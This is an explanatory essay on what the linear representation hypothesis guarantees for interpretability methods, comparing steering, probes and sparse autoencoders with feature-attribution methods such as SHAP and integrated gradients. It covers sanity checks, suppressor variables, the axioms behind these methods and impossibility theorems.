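# What the Linear Representation Hypothesis Guarantees for Interpretability Methods

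## Directions, explanations and what a guarantee is

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how neural networks store information. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants, which engineers set by training it on examples. Partway through its calculation, the network produces a long list of intermediate numbers. According to the hypothesis, recognisable properties of the input, such as the language of a text, correspond to directions in the space of all such lists. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

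Interpretability is the study of what trained networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Many of its methods assume the linear representation hypothesis. Some advocates of these methods also claim that the hypothesis gives them a formal grounding that older explanation techniques, such as heatmaps over an image, never had. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "formal grounding" means.

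### Four uses of an activation

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes that to the next layer. The list a layer computes for a given input is called the layer's activation, written h below. It contains several thousand numbers, so h is a point in a space with that many dimensions.

A single number in the list need not mean anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes individual neurons (single entries in the list) that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. This is one reason researchers turned to directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries. A feature here is a property of the input that activations may encode, such as "is in French". Suppose a researcher has fed a model many French and English sentences and recorded the activations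 at one layer.

A linear probe is a formula for reading the feature from the activation h. The researcher labels the sentences by language and fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b (multiply each entry of h by its weight, sum the results and add b) is positive for French and negative for English. If the formula also works on new sentences, a linear function can extract the language from the activation, but the probe alone cannot show that the model uses this information.

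Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its output. For example, they might subtract the average English activation from the average French one, scale the difference, and add it while the model processes an English prompt. The steering has worked if the model continues in French.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that needs no labels. Its encoder computes how strongly each entry in a large dictionary of directions is present in h, and its decoder rebuilds h by adding up the few directions that are present (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers then check which texts activate a given entry, and may find one that responds to French.

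Concept erasure aims to remove the feature so that no linear probe can distinguish French from English afterwards. In the simplest version, the researcher picks a unit vector u and replaces h with h − (u·h)u, which has no component along u. Removing one direction does not always achieve the aim.

One picture connects the four. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis the most prominent proposal for unifying interpretability methods, and writes it as a sum: h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present in the input. If that is how the network works, "French" is one term of the sum. A probe measures how much of the term is there, steering adds more of it, a sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list of terms, and erasure subtracts one. (Whether the probe's weights and the added vector must then point the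 same way is a separate matter, and a less obvious one than the formula suggests.)

### Scoring the input instead

Feature attribution methods explain a model's output by scoring each part of the input. Suppose a model classifies "Le chat dort on the sofa" as French. An attribution method scores each word by how much it contributed to that classification, perhaps giving "chat" a high score and "the" a negative one. For a photograph, the method scores pixels, and the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. Many of these methods compute the scores from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly.

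Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the two research traditions by the questions they address. Attribution research developed around why a model made one particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability around how a model solves a whole class of problems. In the example, the score on "chat" applies only to a single sentence, while a French direction is supposed to work for every sentence.

Critics of attribution methods object that "which words mattered?" has no settled meaning. A word might matter because deleting it would flip the verdict, or because replacing it with its English counterpart would, and one can be true without the other. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that the methods give such different answers for the same prediction that they cannot all be formalising one idea of importance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable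 AI needs formalization*, object that popular methods systematically give weight to input features that are independent of the thing being predicted, and they attribute this to the methods' failure to address well-defined problems.

There is also survey evidence, but it doesn't clearly favor linear methods over attribution. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer fixed yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve. These figures are approximate, since the team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Papers on attribution and saliency made up 18% of the sample, 31% were on concept-based explanation, in which the survey includes sparse autoencoders,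 and 19% were on mechanistic interpretability. The 11% therefore describes the whole field, including work on directions.

### The demand for hypotheses that can fail

The argument that interpretability needs firmer foundations is older than the current interest in directions. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) used saliency maps and the study of single neurons, two popular families of methods, as case studies and argued that both rested on untested intuition. Researchers assumed that a method reflected something real about the network, and that a few striking examples represented the general case. For saliency, Leavitt and Morcos could point to experiments in which resetting all the network's weights at random barely changed the maps that many methods produced.

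Leavitt and Morcos discuss a well-known neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. When other researchers switched the neuron off, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely suffered. In their own experiment, Leavitt and Morcos penalised a network during training for developing neurons that respond selectively to one class of image. The network mostly worked without such neurons, and sometimes performed better. So a neuron can have a clear and appealing interpretation and still matter little to what the network does.

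They proposed stating hypotheses that could turn out false, and they worked through an example in four steps. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function" is very weak, since nobody can say what would count against it. Predicting that selective neurons exist is a little better, but finding them would prove little. A respectable version predicts that accuracy will fall when the experimenter disables those neurons. The strong version predicts how much it will fall and on which inputs. For example, disabling neurons selective for curves should hurt accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. The strong version also includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons. If it does, zeroing the activity along a curve direction should do more damage than disabling single neurons.

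That rival prediction tests directions with a crude form of concept erasure. Leavitt and Morcos showed what a serious test of the linear representation hypothesis might look like, but they did not endorse the hypothesis. A slogan such as "networks represent features as directions" ranks near the bottom of their scale until someone specifies the features, the network and the expected size of the effect.

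Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, judge that causal and mechanistic methods now come closer to the 2020 standard, with hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. They also list three remaining defects. Changing one supposed feature often shifts several behaviours; the same change works on one input and fails on a similar one; and several different features can influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to choose the true cause. This is a position paper, so its grading is a matter of judgement, but the defects are specific enough to check for in a given study.

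### Axioms, hypotheses and theorems

"Formal grounding" can refer to at least three different things, and arguments about interpretability often slide from one to another.

An axiom here is a condition that somebody requires explanations to meet. Leavitt and Morcos describe two that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for attribution in 2017. Sensitivity requires a method to give credit to an input feature if changing that feature alone changes the prediction, and zero to any feature the network does not depend on. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks with identical outputs, even if their internals differ. A proof or counterexample can show whether a method meets either condition, but not whether the condition was the right one to impose. Implementation invariance rules out any explanation that depends on a network's internals beyond their effect on the output.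 A probe for French violates it, because two networks can agree on every output and have quite different activations. This is hardly a defect, since a probe is meant to describe the inside of one network.

A hypothesis is a claim about the network that can be false, such as "At layer 15 of this model, some linear function of the activation separates French from English news sentences with at most 1% error." To test it, a researcher has to collect sentences, fit a probe and count mistakes. The claim may hold at layer 15 but fail at layer 2. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) draws a similar distinction between claims that analysis can refute, such as that a function has a certain symmetry, and claims that need an experiment.

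A theorem states what follows if its assumptions hold. A guarantee, in the strict sense, is a theorem about a method's result, and steering allows a very short one. Let e be an English sentence and f its French translation. Assume that one fixed vector v separates every such pair at some layer:

h(f) = h(e) + v.

The second assumption is that the rest of the network computes its output from this activation alone, so the output is g(h) for some function g. Steering the English sentence by adding v gives the output g(h(e) + v). By the first assumption, this equals g(h(f)), the network's output for the French sentence. This holds for any g, however nonlinear the later layers are.

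The result is exact because the assumption is exact, and real activations are unlikely to satisfy it exactly. Suppose the difference between French and English varies from sentence to sentence, so that h(f) = h(e) + v + r(e), where r(e) is the part of the difference that the fixed vector v doesn't capture. The steered activation is then off by r(e). The original argument doesn't limit how much this error affects the output of g, so even a small error could in principle change the output completely. We can still get a guarantee if we also assume that g magnifies differences by at most some factor L. The steered output is then within L·‖r(e)‖ of the correct one, where ‖r(e)‖ is the length of r(e). Applying this bound requires measuring r(e) across many sentences and finding a value for L, and for a deep network, any L we can prove may be too large for the bound to be useful.

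Published theorems show the same dependence. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It proves that increasing the steering strength never lowers the expected value of the chosen quantity. The proof assumes an exact linear probe for that quantity, which the paper defends as an idealised limit that a sufficiently expressive representation can approach as its dimension grows. The paper leaves guarantees for probes with ordinary errors to future work. The theorem therefore does not yet cover an actual robot, which has a network of fixed size and a probe that makes some mistakes.

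A theorem that assumes a hypothesis about the network can have a valid proof and still reach a false conclusion about a particular model if the hypothesis doesn't hold for that model. Proofs about attribution axioms avoid this problem, since a proof that a method satisfies sensitivity holds for every network to which the method's formula applies. However, the property they guarantee may not be the one the user cares about. Methods based on directions aim at more informative conclusions, but those conclusions require empirical evidence that the hypothesis holds.

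Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet rigorously proven the field's core hypotheses, including this one. The survey by Lee and colleagues sorts papers by how they use the linear representation hypothesis. Five derive theoretical results from it and nearly forty assume it to justify a method, compared with eleven that offer supporting examples. If the hypothesis turns out to be false for some model, layer or feature, the derived results no longer apply there. The experimental findings remain valid as observations about particular models, but the justification for using a linear method no longer holds, and a nonlinear method might have found more.

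A method can still work without the guarantee. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the hypothesis as the basis for steering vectors but observes that satisfying it partially is often enough. For example, a researcher can steer a model into French with a vector that doesn't meet the conditions of any theorem, but has no assurance that the vector will work on the next sentence.

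### What a precise hypothesis could add

Stating the hypothesis exactly might bring three advantages. The most basic is that it becomes testable, because an exact statement specifies in advance what would count against it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly argues that researchers should worry less about whether a finding looks explanatory and more about what quantity it estimates, what assumptions it relies on, how uncertain the estimate is, and which rival accounts of the computation it excludes.

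Results can also be derived from an exact statement, as in the steering example. Once an assumption is confirmed in a given model and layer, every theorem that uses it applies there. Theorems that use a different assumption need a separate check. For example, an accurate French probe does not establish that the representations of every French sentence and its translation differ by the same vector.

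The remaining advantage is that readers can check whether two studies claim the same thing. At present this is often hard. The survey by Lee and colleagues uses gender as an example. One well-known study asked whether a fixed vector turns masculine nouns such as "king" into feminine ones such as "queen". Another looked at gender bias in whole sentences, such as ones that begin "I asked the nurse a question". Both count as evidence that networks represent gender linearly, yet either result could hold without the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

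*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes that every study state its target quantity, the interventions it allows, and the set of explanations that its evidence cannot distinguish. For example, one study of French might fit a probe at a middle layer while another steers at the last layer. Each could cite the other as support for the linear representation hypothesis, but stating these three things would show that they had tested different claims.

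## What feature-attribution methods promise and where they fail

Attribution methods have axioms, a uniqueness theorem and, in one branch of the field, exact guarantees. The argument for linear methods is therefore wrong to assume that attribution lacks comparable mathematical foundations. But experiments support the criticism of attribution methods, and proofs show that some of the axioms do not deliver what users want from them.

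### The random-network control

A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so a saliency map that helps an engineer debug the network should change when the weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and computed the maps again. In one version they randomised the layers one after another, from the output back to the input, so that the network lost more of its training at each step. In another they randomised only one layer. They compared each new map with the original, partly by rank correlation, which measures how similar the pixels' importance rankings are in two maps.

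In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they cannot be showing how images relate to their labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had their trained weights randomized.

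Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over scaled-down versions of the input, gave a mixed result. After the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized, the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map, and ranking the pixels by the absolute value of their scores gave much the same order as before. But when the scores kept their signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The method multiplies the averaged gradient by the input, so a black background pixel with value zero scores zero whatever the network does, and the image remains visible in the map. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using a network or training data.

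A method that fails this control cannot be describing what the network learned. Passing is much weaker evidence, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object and trained separate networks to name different ones. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from a random network's maps. Perhaps the decisive region in ordinary photographs is usually also the one with the most edges, so the original test could not separate the two.

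Researchers still use this control. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier and finds that the maps change a great deal. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't support so strong a conclusion. Researchers have also run random-network controls on sparse autoencoders and on causal tests of network internals, so the difficulty is not limited to attribution.

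A more demanding experiment tests whether a map reflects one particular thing the network learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to tell them apart. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third had no watermarks.

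Networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy as the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the network rates a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat. Accuracy was 0.92 on data similar to the training data and fell to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. A good attribution method should therefore give the watermark more importance in these networks than in the others.

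None of the five methods tested was useful for telling whether a network had learned to rely on the watermark. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. A well-known 2019 demonstration had used one of these methods, with the same settings, to show that a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues reproduced the highlighted watermark, but they also found that the method highlighted watermarks for networks that had never seen one in training.

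There are two reasons for caution. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before comparing the maps, which discarded the sign, the part of integrated gradients that did respond to the weights in the 2018 experiments. Adding watermarks also lowered the accuracy of the networks trained without them, from 0.90 to 0.85 on the data where dog images had more watermarks. The watermark evidently affected those networks' outputs too, so whether a non-zero score for it is an error depends on what the score is supposed to mean.

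### Large weights on useless inputs

Haufe and colleagues work out this ambiguity in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Here it is with one sign changed. A model has two input features:

x₁ = s + n,  x₂ = n.

The model must predict s, and n is noise independent of s. Haufe and colleagues also describe a medical version, in which blood pressure is related to a disease and age is not, but normal blood pressure rises with age. Here x₁ is the blood pressure reading, s is the part related to the disease, and n is the part due to age.

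A linear model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)n. This equals s for every patient only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. So x₂ gets a weight equal in magnitude to that of x₁, although x₂ alone contains no information about s. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

Haufe and colleagues also analyse a case where the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated, so it does not cancel perfectly. The best linear model still puts weight on the uninformative input, and this weight can be arbitrarily large relative to the weight on the informative input.

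They then state the statistical association property, which many uses of attribution tacitly require. A method has this property if every input feature it gives a non-zero score is statistically related to the target. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input), SHAP and several other methods violate it. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so in the example it gives x₂ a score of −1.

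This can mislead an audit. Suppose the model in the example is used for hiring, and x₂ encodes a protected attribute such as age. The output equals s, which is independent of n, because the large weight on x₂ cancels the n in the other input. A regulator who sees that weight may conclude that the model discriminates by age. If the regulator then orders the company to delete x₂, the remaining input is s + n, and the predictions start to depend on age.

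Researchers often test whether attribution scores are "faithful" by deleting the highly scored input features and seeing whether accuracy falls. Deleting x₂ does reduce accuracy, so its score passes this test and the mistake goes undetected.

A method that relates each input feature separately to the model's output, instead of using the jointly fitted weights, gets this case right. The covariance of x₁ with the output s is the variance of s, and the covariance of x₂ with s is zero, so only x₁ gets credit. Haufe and colleagues report extensions of this idea to nonlinear models, and these satisfy the association property under stated conditions, so attribution can meet a formally defined standard of correctness.

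The same caution applies to models that people regard as transparent. Interpreting even a linear model's weights requires knowledge of the data. A linear probe is a linear model, so a large probe weight has the same two possible meanings.

### The axioms of SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP, one of the most popular attribution methods, applies a formula that the game theorist L. S. Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are m input features and the payoff is the output f(x). For any subset A of the input features, let

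val(A) = the average output of f when the input features in A have their actual values and the rest vary.

The score of input feature i is

φᵢ = Σ w(A) · [val(A ∪ {i}) − val(A)],  with w(A) = |A|! (m − |A| − 1)! / m!,

where the sum runs over all subsets A that do not contain i. The weights w(A) have a simple interpretation. Reveal the input features one at a time in random order, note how much the average output moves when i appears, and average that movement over all orders.

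Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness (also called efficiency): φ₁ + … + φₘ = f(x) − val(∅), so the scores account for the whole difference between this output and the average output.
- Symmetry: if val(A ∪ {i}) = val(A ∪ {j}) for every A that contains neither, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
- Null player: if val(A ∪ {i}) = val(A) for every A, then φᵢ = 0.
- Additivity: the scores for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the separate scores.

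Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. The score is the average gradient along the way, multiplied by the change in that input feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Integrated gradients is also complete. By the chain rule, f changes along the line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The method is also linear, meaning that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores.

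These formulas leave some choices open, as the suppressor example shows. Suppose a patient has s = 1 and n = 3, so that x₁ = 4, x₂ = 3 and the model outputs 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3. SHAP gives the same scores if the unrevealed input features vary independently of the revealed ones, with mean zero. But one could instead let them vary as they do in real patients, given the revealed features. If s and n are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the average output given x₁ = 4 is 2, and the SHAP scores become 1.5 and −0.5.

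Each of these sets of attributions sums to 1, as completeness requires, and both SHAP sets satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. The uniqueness theorem determines how to divide a payoff only after someone has chosen val, and whether age matters a lot or a little to this prediction depends on that choice.

Some axioms also conflict with what users want. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (0, 1), only x₂ changes and the output moves from 0 to −1, so the sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero attribution for x₂. The statistical association property forbids this because x₂ is independent of the target. No method can satisfy both conditions for this model and data. A user who asks whether age matters may be asking about the function the model computes, which sensitivity concerns, or about the world that produced the data, which the association property concerns.

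Redundant inputs cause a related problem. Suppose two input features are exact copies. One training run may put all the weight on the first and another all the weight on the second, with identical predictions. A ranking that follows the weights will then reverse between runs. To stay the same, a ranking must misdescribe one of the models or declare a tie. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) generalize this kind of reasoning in *The Attribution Impossibility*. Their theorem, whose proofs they checked by computer, states that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when input features are collinear. ("Complete" here describes the ranking and doesn't mean that scores add up to the output.) Their remedy is to average SHAP scores over an ensemble. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, but the case of two exact copies is easy to verify without it.

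### Explanations with exact guarantees

Logic-based explainability starts by defining what an explanation must establish. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys this work, in which the central object is the abductive explanation. Take a model f and an input v. A set S of input features is sufficient if

for every input x that agrees with v on S, f(x) = f(v).

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of input features that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. For a loan refusal, such a set might be income and existing debt. The model would then refuse any applicant with the same income and debt, whatever the rest of the form contained. That statement is exact and requires no assumption about how the network represents anything. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of input features whose values someone could change to alter the output.

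Marques-Silva uses a small example to show how far this can diverge from SHAP. A decision tree takes three inputs: x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and x₃ is 0, 1 or 2. If x₁ = 1, the output is always ½. If x₁ = 0, the output is 0 unless x₃ = 1, in which case it is 4½ or 2¼ depending on x₂. The input to explain is (1, 1, 2), with output ½. Fixing x₁ settles the output, so the only abductive explanation is {x₁}. (This takes "same output" literally. Marques-Silva prints a tolerance of ½, at which {x₃} would be an explanation as well, but the example works for any smaller tolerance.)

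SHAP gives x₁ a score of exactly zero, x₂ a score of −0.0625 and x₃ a score of −0.25. The arithmetic is correct. Revealing x₁ first lowers the average output from 13/16 to ½, but revealing it after x₃ raises the average from ¼ to ½. Over all the orders in which the features can be revealed, the effects of revealing x₁ cancel. The scores also satisfy completeness, because they add up to −5/16, which is the output minus its average of 13/16.

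Marques-Silva concludes that SHAP misleads people here, and it would badly mislead anyone who takes a score of zero to mean "had no influence". But x₂ and x₃ are irrelevant only under the logic-based definition of relevance. They do affect the tree's output when x₁ = 0, and SHAP averages over those cases. The advantage of the logic-based definition is that users can tell what follows from the answer.

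Finding such a set can take a lot of computation. The standard procedure starts with every input feature fixed and tries to free them one by one. Each time, a program checks whether any combination of values for the free input features could change the output. If so, the input feature just freed is fixed again. This takes only one check per input feature, but each check can be hard because it must cover every possible combination, not just a sample. The check is fast for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and some other simple model families. For random forests and other tree ensembles, it is intractable in the worst case, though modern logic solvers can often do it in practice.

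The approach struggles with neural networks. Marques-Silva describes medium and large networks as a challenge since 2019, without giving a size for "medium". The most promising route weakens the guarantee so that it covers only inputs within a chosen distance of v. Researchers can then use existing tools that check whether small changes to an input can alter a network's answer, and Marques-Silva reports that this has significantly extended the size of network they can explain. However, each check is about as hard as verifying robustness, and the standard procedure needs 50,176 checks for a classifier of 224 × 224 pixel greyscale images. The survey mentions only initial applications to language processing, and present-day language models are far larger than the networks these methods can explain.

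Even when the computation succeeds, the explanation may contain too many input features for a person to take in. Researchers have responded with probabilistic versions, which allow the output to change for a small share of inputs. An exact guarantee also doesn't solve the suppressor problem. For the patient with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, the output can still vary with x₂ when only x₁ is fixed, so the only abductive explanation is {x₁, x₂}. Including age is correct because the explanation describes the function.

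### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that a method satisfying two seemingly modest requirements, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorem requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

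One input feature is enough to see how this can happen. Suppose that x = 1, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether a small increase in x would raise the output. Consider two models:

f(x) = x  and  g(x) = 3x − 2x².

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. At x = 1, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of −1, so the right answer is "yes" for f and "no" for g. But with only one input feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output minus the baseline output, which is 1 for both models.

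Any rule that turns scores into answers, even a randomized one, gets the same score for f and g, so it returns "yes" with the same probability p for both. It is right about f with probability p and right about g with probability 1 − p. Returning "yes" with probability p without looking at the models would do exactly as well. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here. Over the class of models, any increase in the probability of correctly returning "yes" reduces the probability of correctly returning "no" by at least as much.

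With more input features, the same construction works for a model that is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients are linear, so they handle such a sum term by term, and f or g can be one of the terms. The richness condition is needed because the construction requires models that can curve between the baseline and the input. If every model in the class were a straight line, the user could recover the slope exactly by dividing the score by the change in x.

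Bilodeau and colleagues name SHAP and integrated gradients as examples of methods the theorem covers. Their results apply to describing the model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features (ones the model relies on but should not), and recourse (finding a change that would reverse a decision). The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, because gradients do not generally add up to a difference in outputs. In the example, the gradient gives the right answer for both models, but only for very small changes in x. The theorem also does not apply to abductive explanations, because they are not scores.

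This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist in the class, but not how common they are among the networks people train. SHAP might work well for most real networks, but a user who has only the scores cannot tell whether their network is an exception. The axioms are no reason to assume it isn't, since the proof relies on two of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then querying the model directly. In the example, the user can compute the output at x = 1.1, which is 1.1 for f and 0.88 for g. This answers the question with one extra evaluation. Many input features and larger changes require more evaluations, but each one helps answer the question.

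### A missing purpose or a missing causal model

In each of these failures, the mathematics is sound but the user wanted to know something else. Moshkovitz and colleagues see the same pattern across explainability research, and blame a habit of inventing methods before saying what they are for. About a fifth of the papers in their survey emphasised theory, but the theory mostly dealt with side issues. Some 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a study with human users.

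They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular family of methods. Twenty-four people had used it, and between them they named 16 different techniques. Ten respondents said rigorous research backing had influenced their choice of method, while 18 mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 26 found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. The sample is small, and satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence of confusion about how to evaluate explanations than of the methods' usefulness.

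Moshkovitz and colleagues also criticize sparse autoencoders, which they name alongside feature attribution in the first sentence of their abstract as techniques whose explanations rarely influence real work. They object that nobody has formally defined the "concepts" that such methods extract, and that users must choose a sparsity level, nonlinearity and architecture without a formal account of how those choices affect what the results mean. They exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding, so their criticism applies to a sparse autoencoder offered to a company as an auditing tool but not to one that a researcher uses to study how networks store information.

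The linear representation hypothesis could address part of this objection because it includes a proposed definition of a concept inside a network, but an auditor would need more than that definition alone to know what to do with a concept.

Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that a ground truth for checking explanations exists, although many people blame the field's disagreements on the lack of one. He identifies this ground truth as a causal model, which consists of a list of variables, equations stating how each depends on its direct causes, and a probability distribution for influences from outside the model. He sorts the field's questions into six, from "What underlying factors generate the data?" to "Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?", and proves that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering all six.

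The proofs are less informative than they sound. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model's predictions, so sufficiency follows almost immediately. For necessity, he assumes that any two different causal models in the class disagree on at least one of the six questions, so a wrong model must get at least one wrong. The definition of a correct answer is the part that needs defending. Karimi calls it an ideal to approximate, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which people usually can't compute but can still use as a target for real classifiers.

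The suppressor example supports him. In its causal model, s and n both affect the blood pressure reading x₁, n alone determines x₂, and the predictor's output is x₁ − x₂. This is enough to answer three questions that a single score for age does not separate. Changing n would not change the disease. If n changed in a real patient, the output would stay the same, because x₁ and x₂ would change by the same amount. Editing x₂ in the patient's record without changing x₁ would change the output.

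But finding the causal model is hard, as Karimi acknowledges. Hidden common causes can mislead the search, the data it requires can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal models may fit the same observations. He accepts that correlation-based scores may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or anomalies.

Questions about the network itself are easier to answer. Researchers don't have to infer its causal structure from data, because they can see every weight and set any activation to any value. For this reason, Karimi calls mechanistic interpretability a prime example of exact causal discovery. But the causal model has billions of parts, and people can use it only after grouping those parts into a manageable number of meaningful variables. Directions in activation space are one proposal for those variables.

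## What the linear representation hypothesis states and whether it can be false

Researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several claims about directions. Some of these claims are very weak, while others are precise enough for a single experiment to refute.

### The 2022 statement

The phrase became popular after Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how very small networks store features. They describe features of the input as directions in activation space, and they split this idea into two properties. Decomposability means that one can describe an activation in terms of features whose meanings do not depend on each other. Linearity means that each feature has its own vector, W₁, W₂ and so on. The activation is the sum from the opening section, with each vector now multiplied by its feature's strength x₁, x₂, …:

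h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

For the sentence "La reine dort", the activation h might be the sum of a French vector, a royalty vector and a female vector, each scaled by its strength. The strengths can depend on the text in complicated ways, as only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear.

The formula by itself excludes nothing. For any network, we can call the first entry of its activation "feature 1", the second "feature 2", and so on, and let each Wᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The formula then holds exactly for every input. Nobody would call these entries concepts, so the hypothesis has content only if something restricts what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. They add that one can redescribe even deliberately nonlinear examples as linear ones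 "with more exotic features".

"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which would admit the trivial example above. The second counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical pattern that a protein-folding network found before chemists did. The third, which the paper provisionally adopts, counts the properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper calls this definition slightly circular and advises against settling on one too early. The third definition also makes a claim about today's model depend on a larger model that may not exist.

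*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* gives an example in which the choice of features determines whether the hypothesis appears false. A network that reverses the sequence 2, 1, 7 has to store the order of the numbers. If the features are the numbers themselves, the activation is a sum of three vectors, and the sum is the same for 2, 7, 1, so the hypothesis seems to be false. If the features are instead pairs such as "7 in third place", the sums differ, and the apparent refutation disappears without any change to the network. But the paper's experiments use 20 numbers and six positions, so this choice requires 120 features instead of 20, and the formula no longer records that "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" have anything in common. The paper prefers a richer formula for this reason.

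*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) closes this loophole by defining the hypothesis only relative to a stated list of properties. An activation can then satisfy the hypothesis for one list and violate it for another.

### All features, or only some

"Networks represent features as directions" does not say how many features. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two readings. Write F for the set of features that a network uses:

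- Weak form: for some or many f in F, there is a direction that represents f.
- Strong form: for every f in F, or the vast majority, there is a direction that represents f.

Finding a direction for French in a model supports the weak form of the hypothesis. The strong form also requires directions for sarcasm, verb tense and every other feature the model uses, including those nobody has thought to look for.

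Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form probably false. One of his reasons is that a system can know something without storing it in any particular place. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it searched many moves ahead and found better positions, but an observer may not be able to read that reason from any activation. Smith follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit.

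This matters because some researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking that each is safe. The list would miss anything the model represents only tacitly. Even if the strong form were true, people might not understand every entry. A direction could store something like a loop counter in a computer program, which has a clear role in the calculation but corresponds to nothing in the text. Smith treats it as a separate assumption that every direction has a single meaning people can understand.

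Lee and colleagues shorten Smith's definitions to "all" and "some". The change matters for testing because one nonlinear feature refutes "all" but not Smith's "the vast majority". Refuting "the vast majority" would require counting a network's features, which researchers have no agreed way to do.

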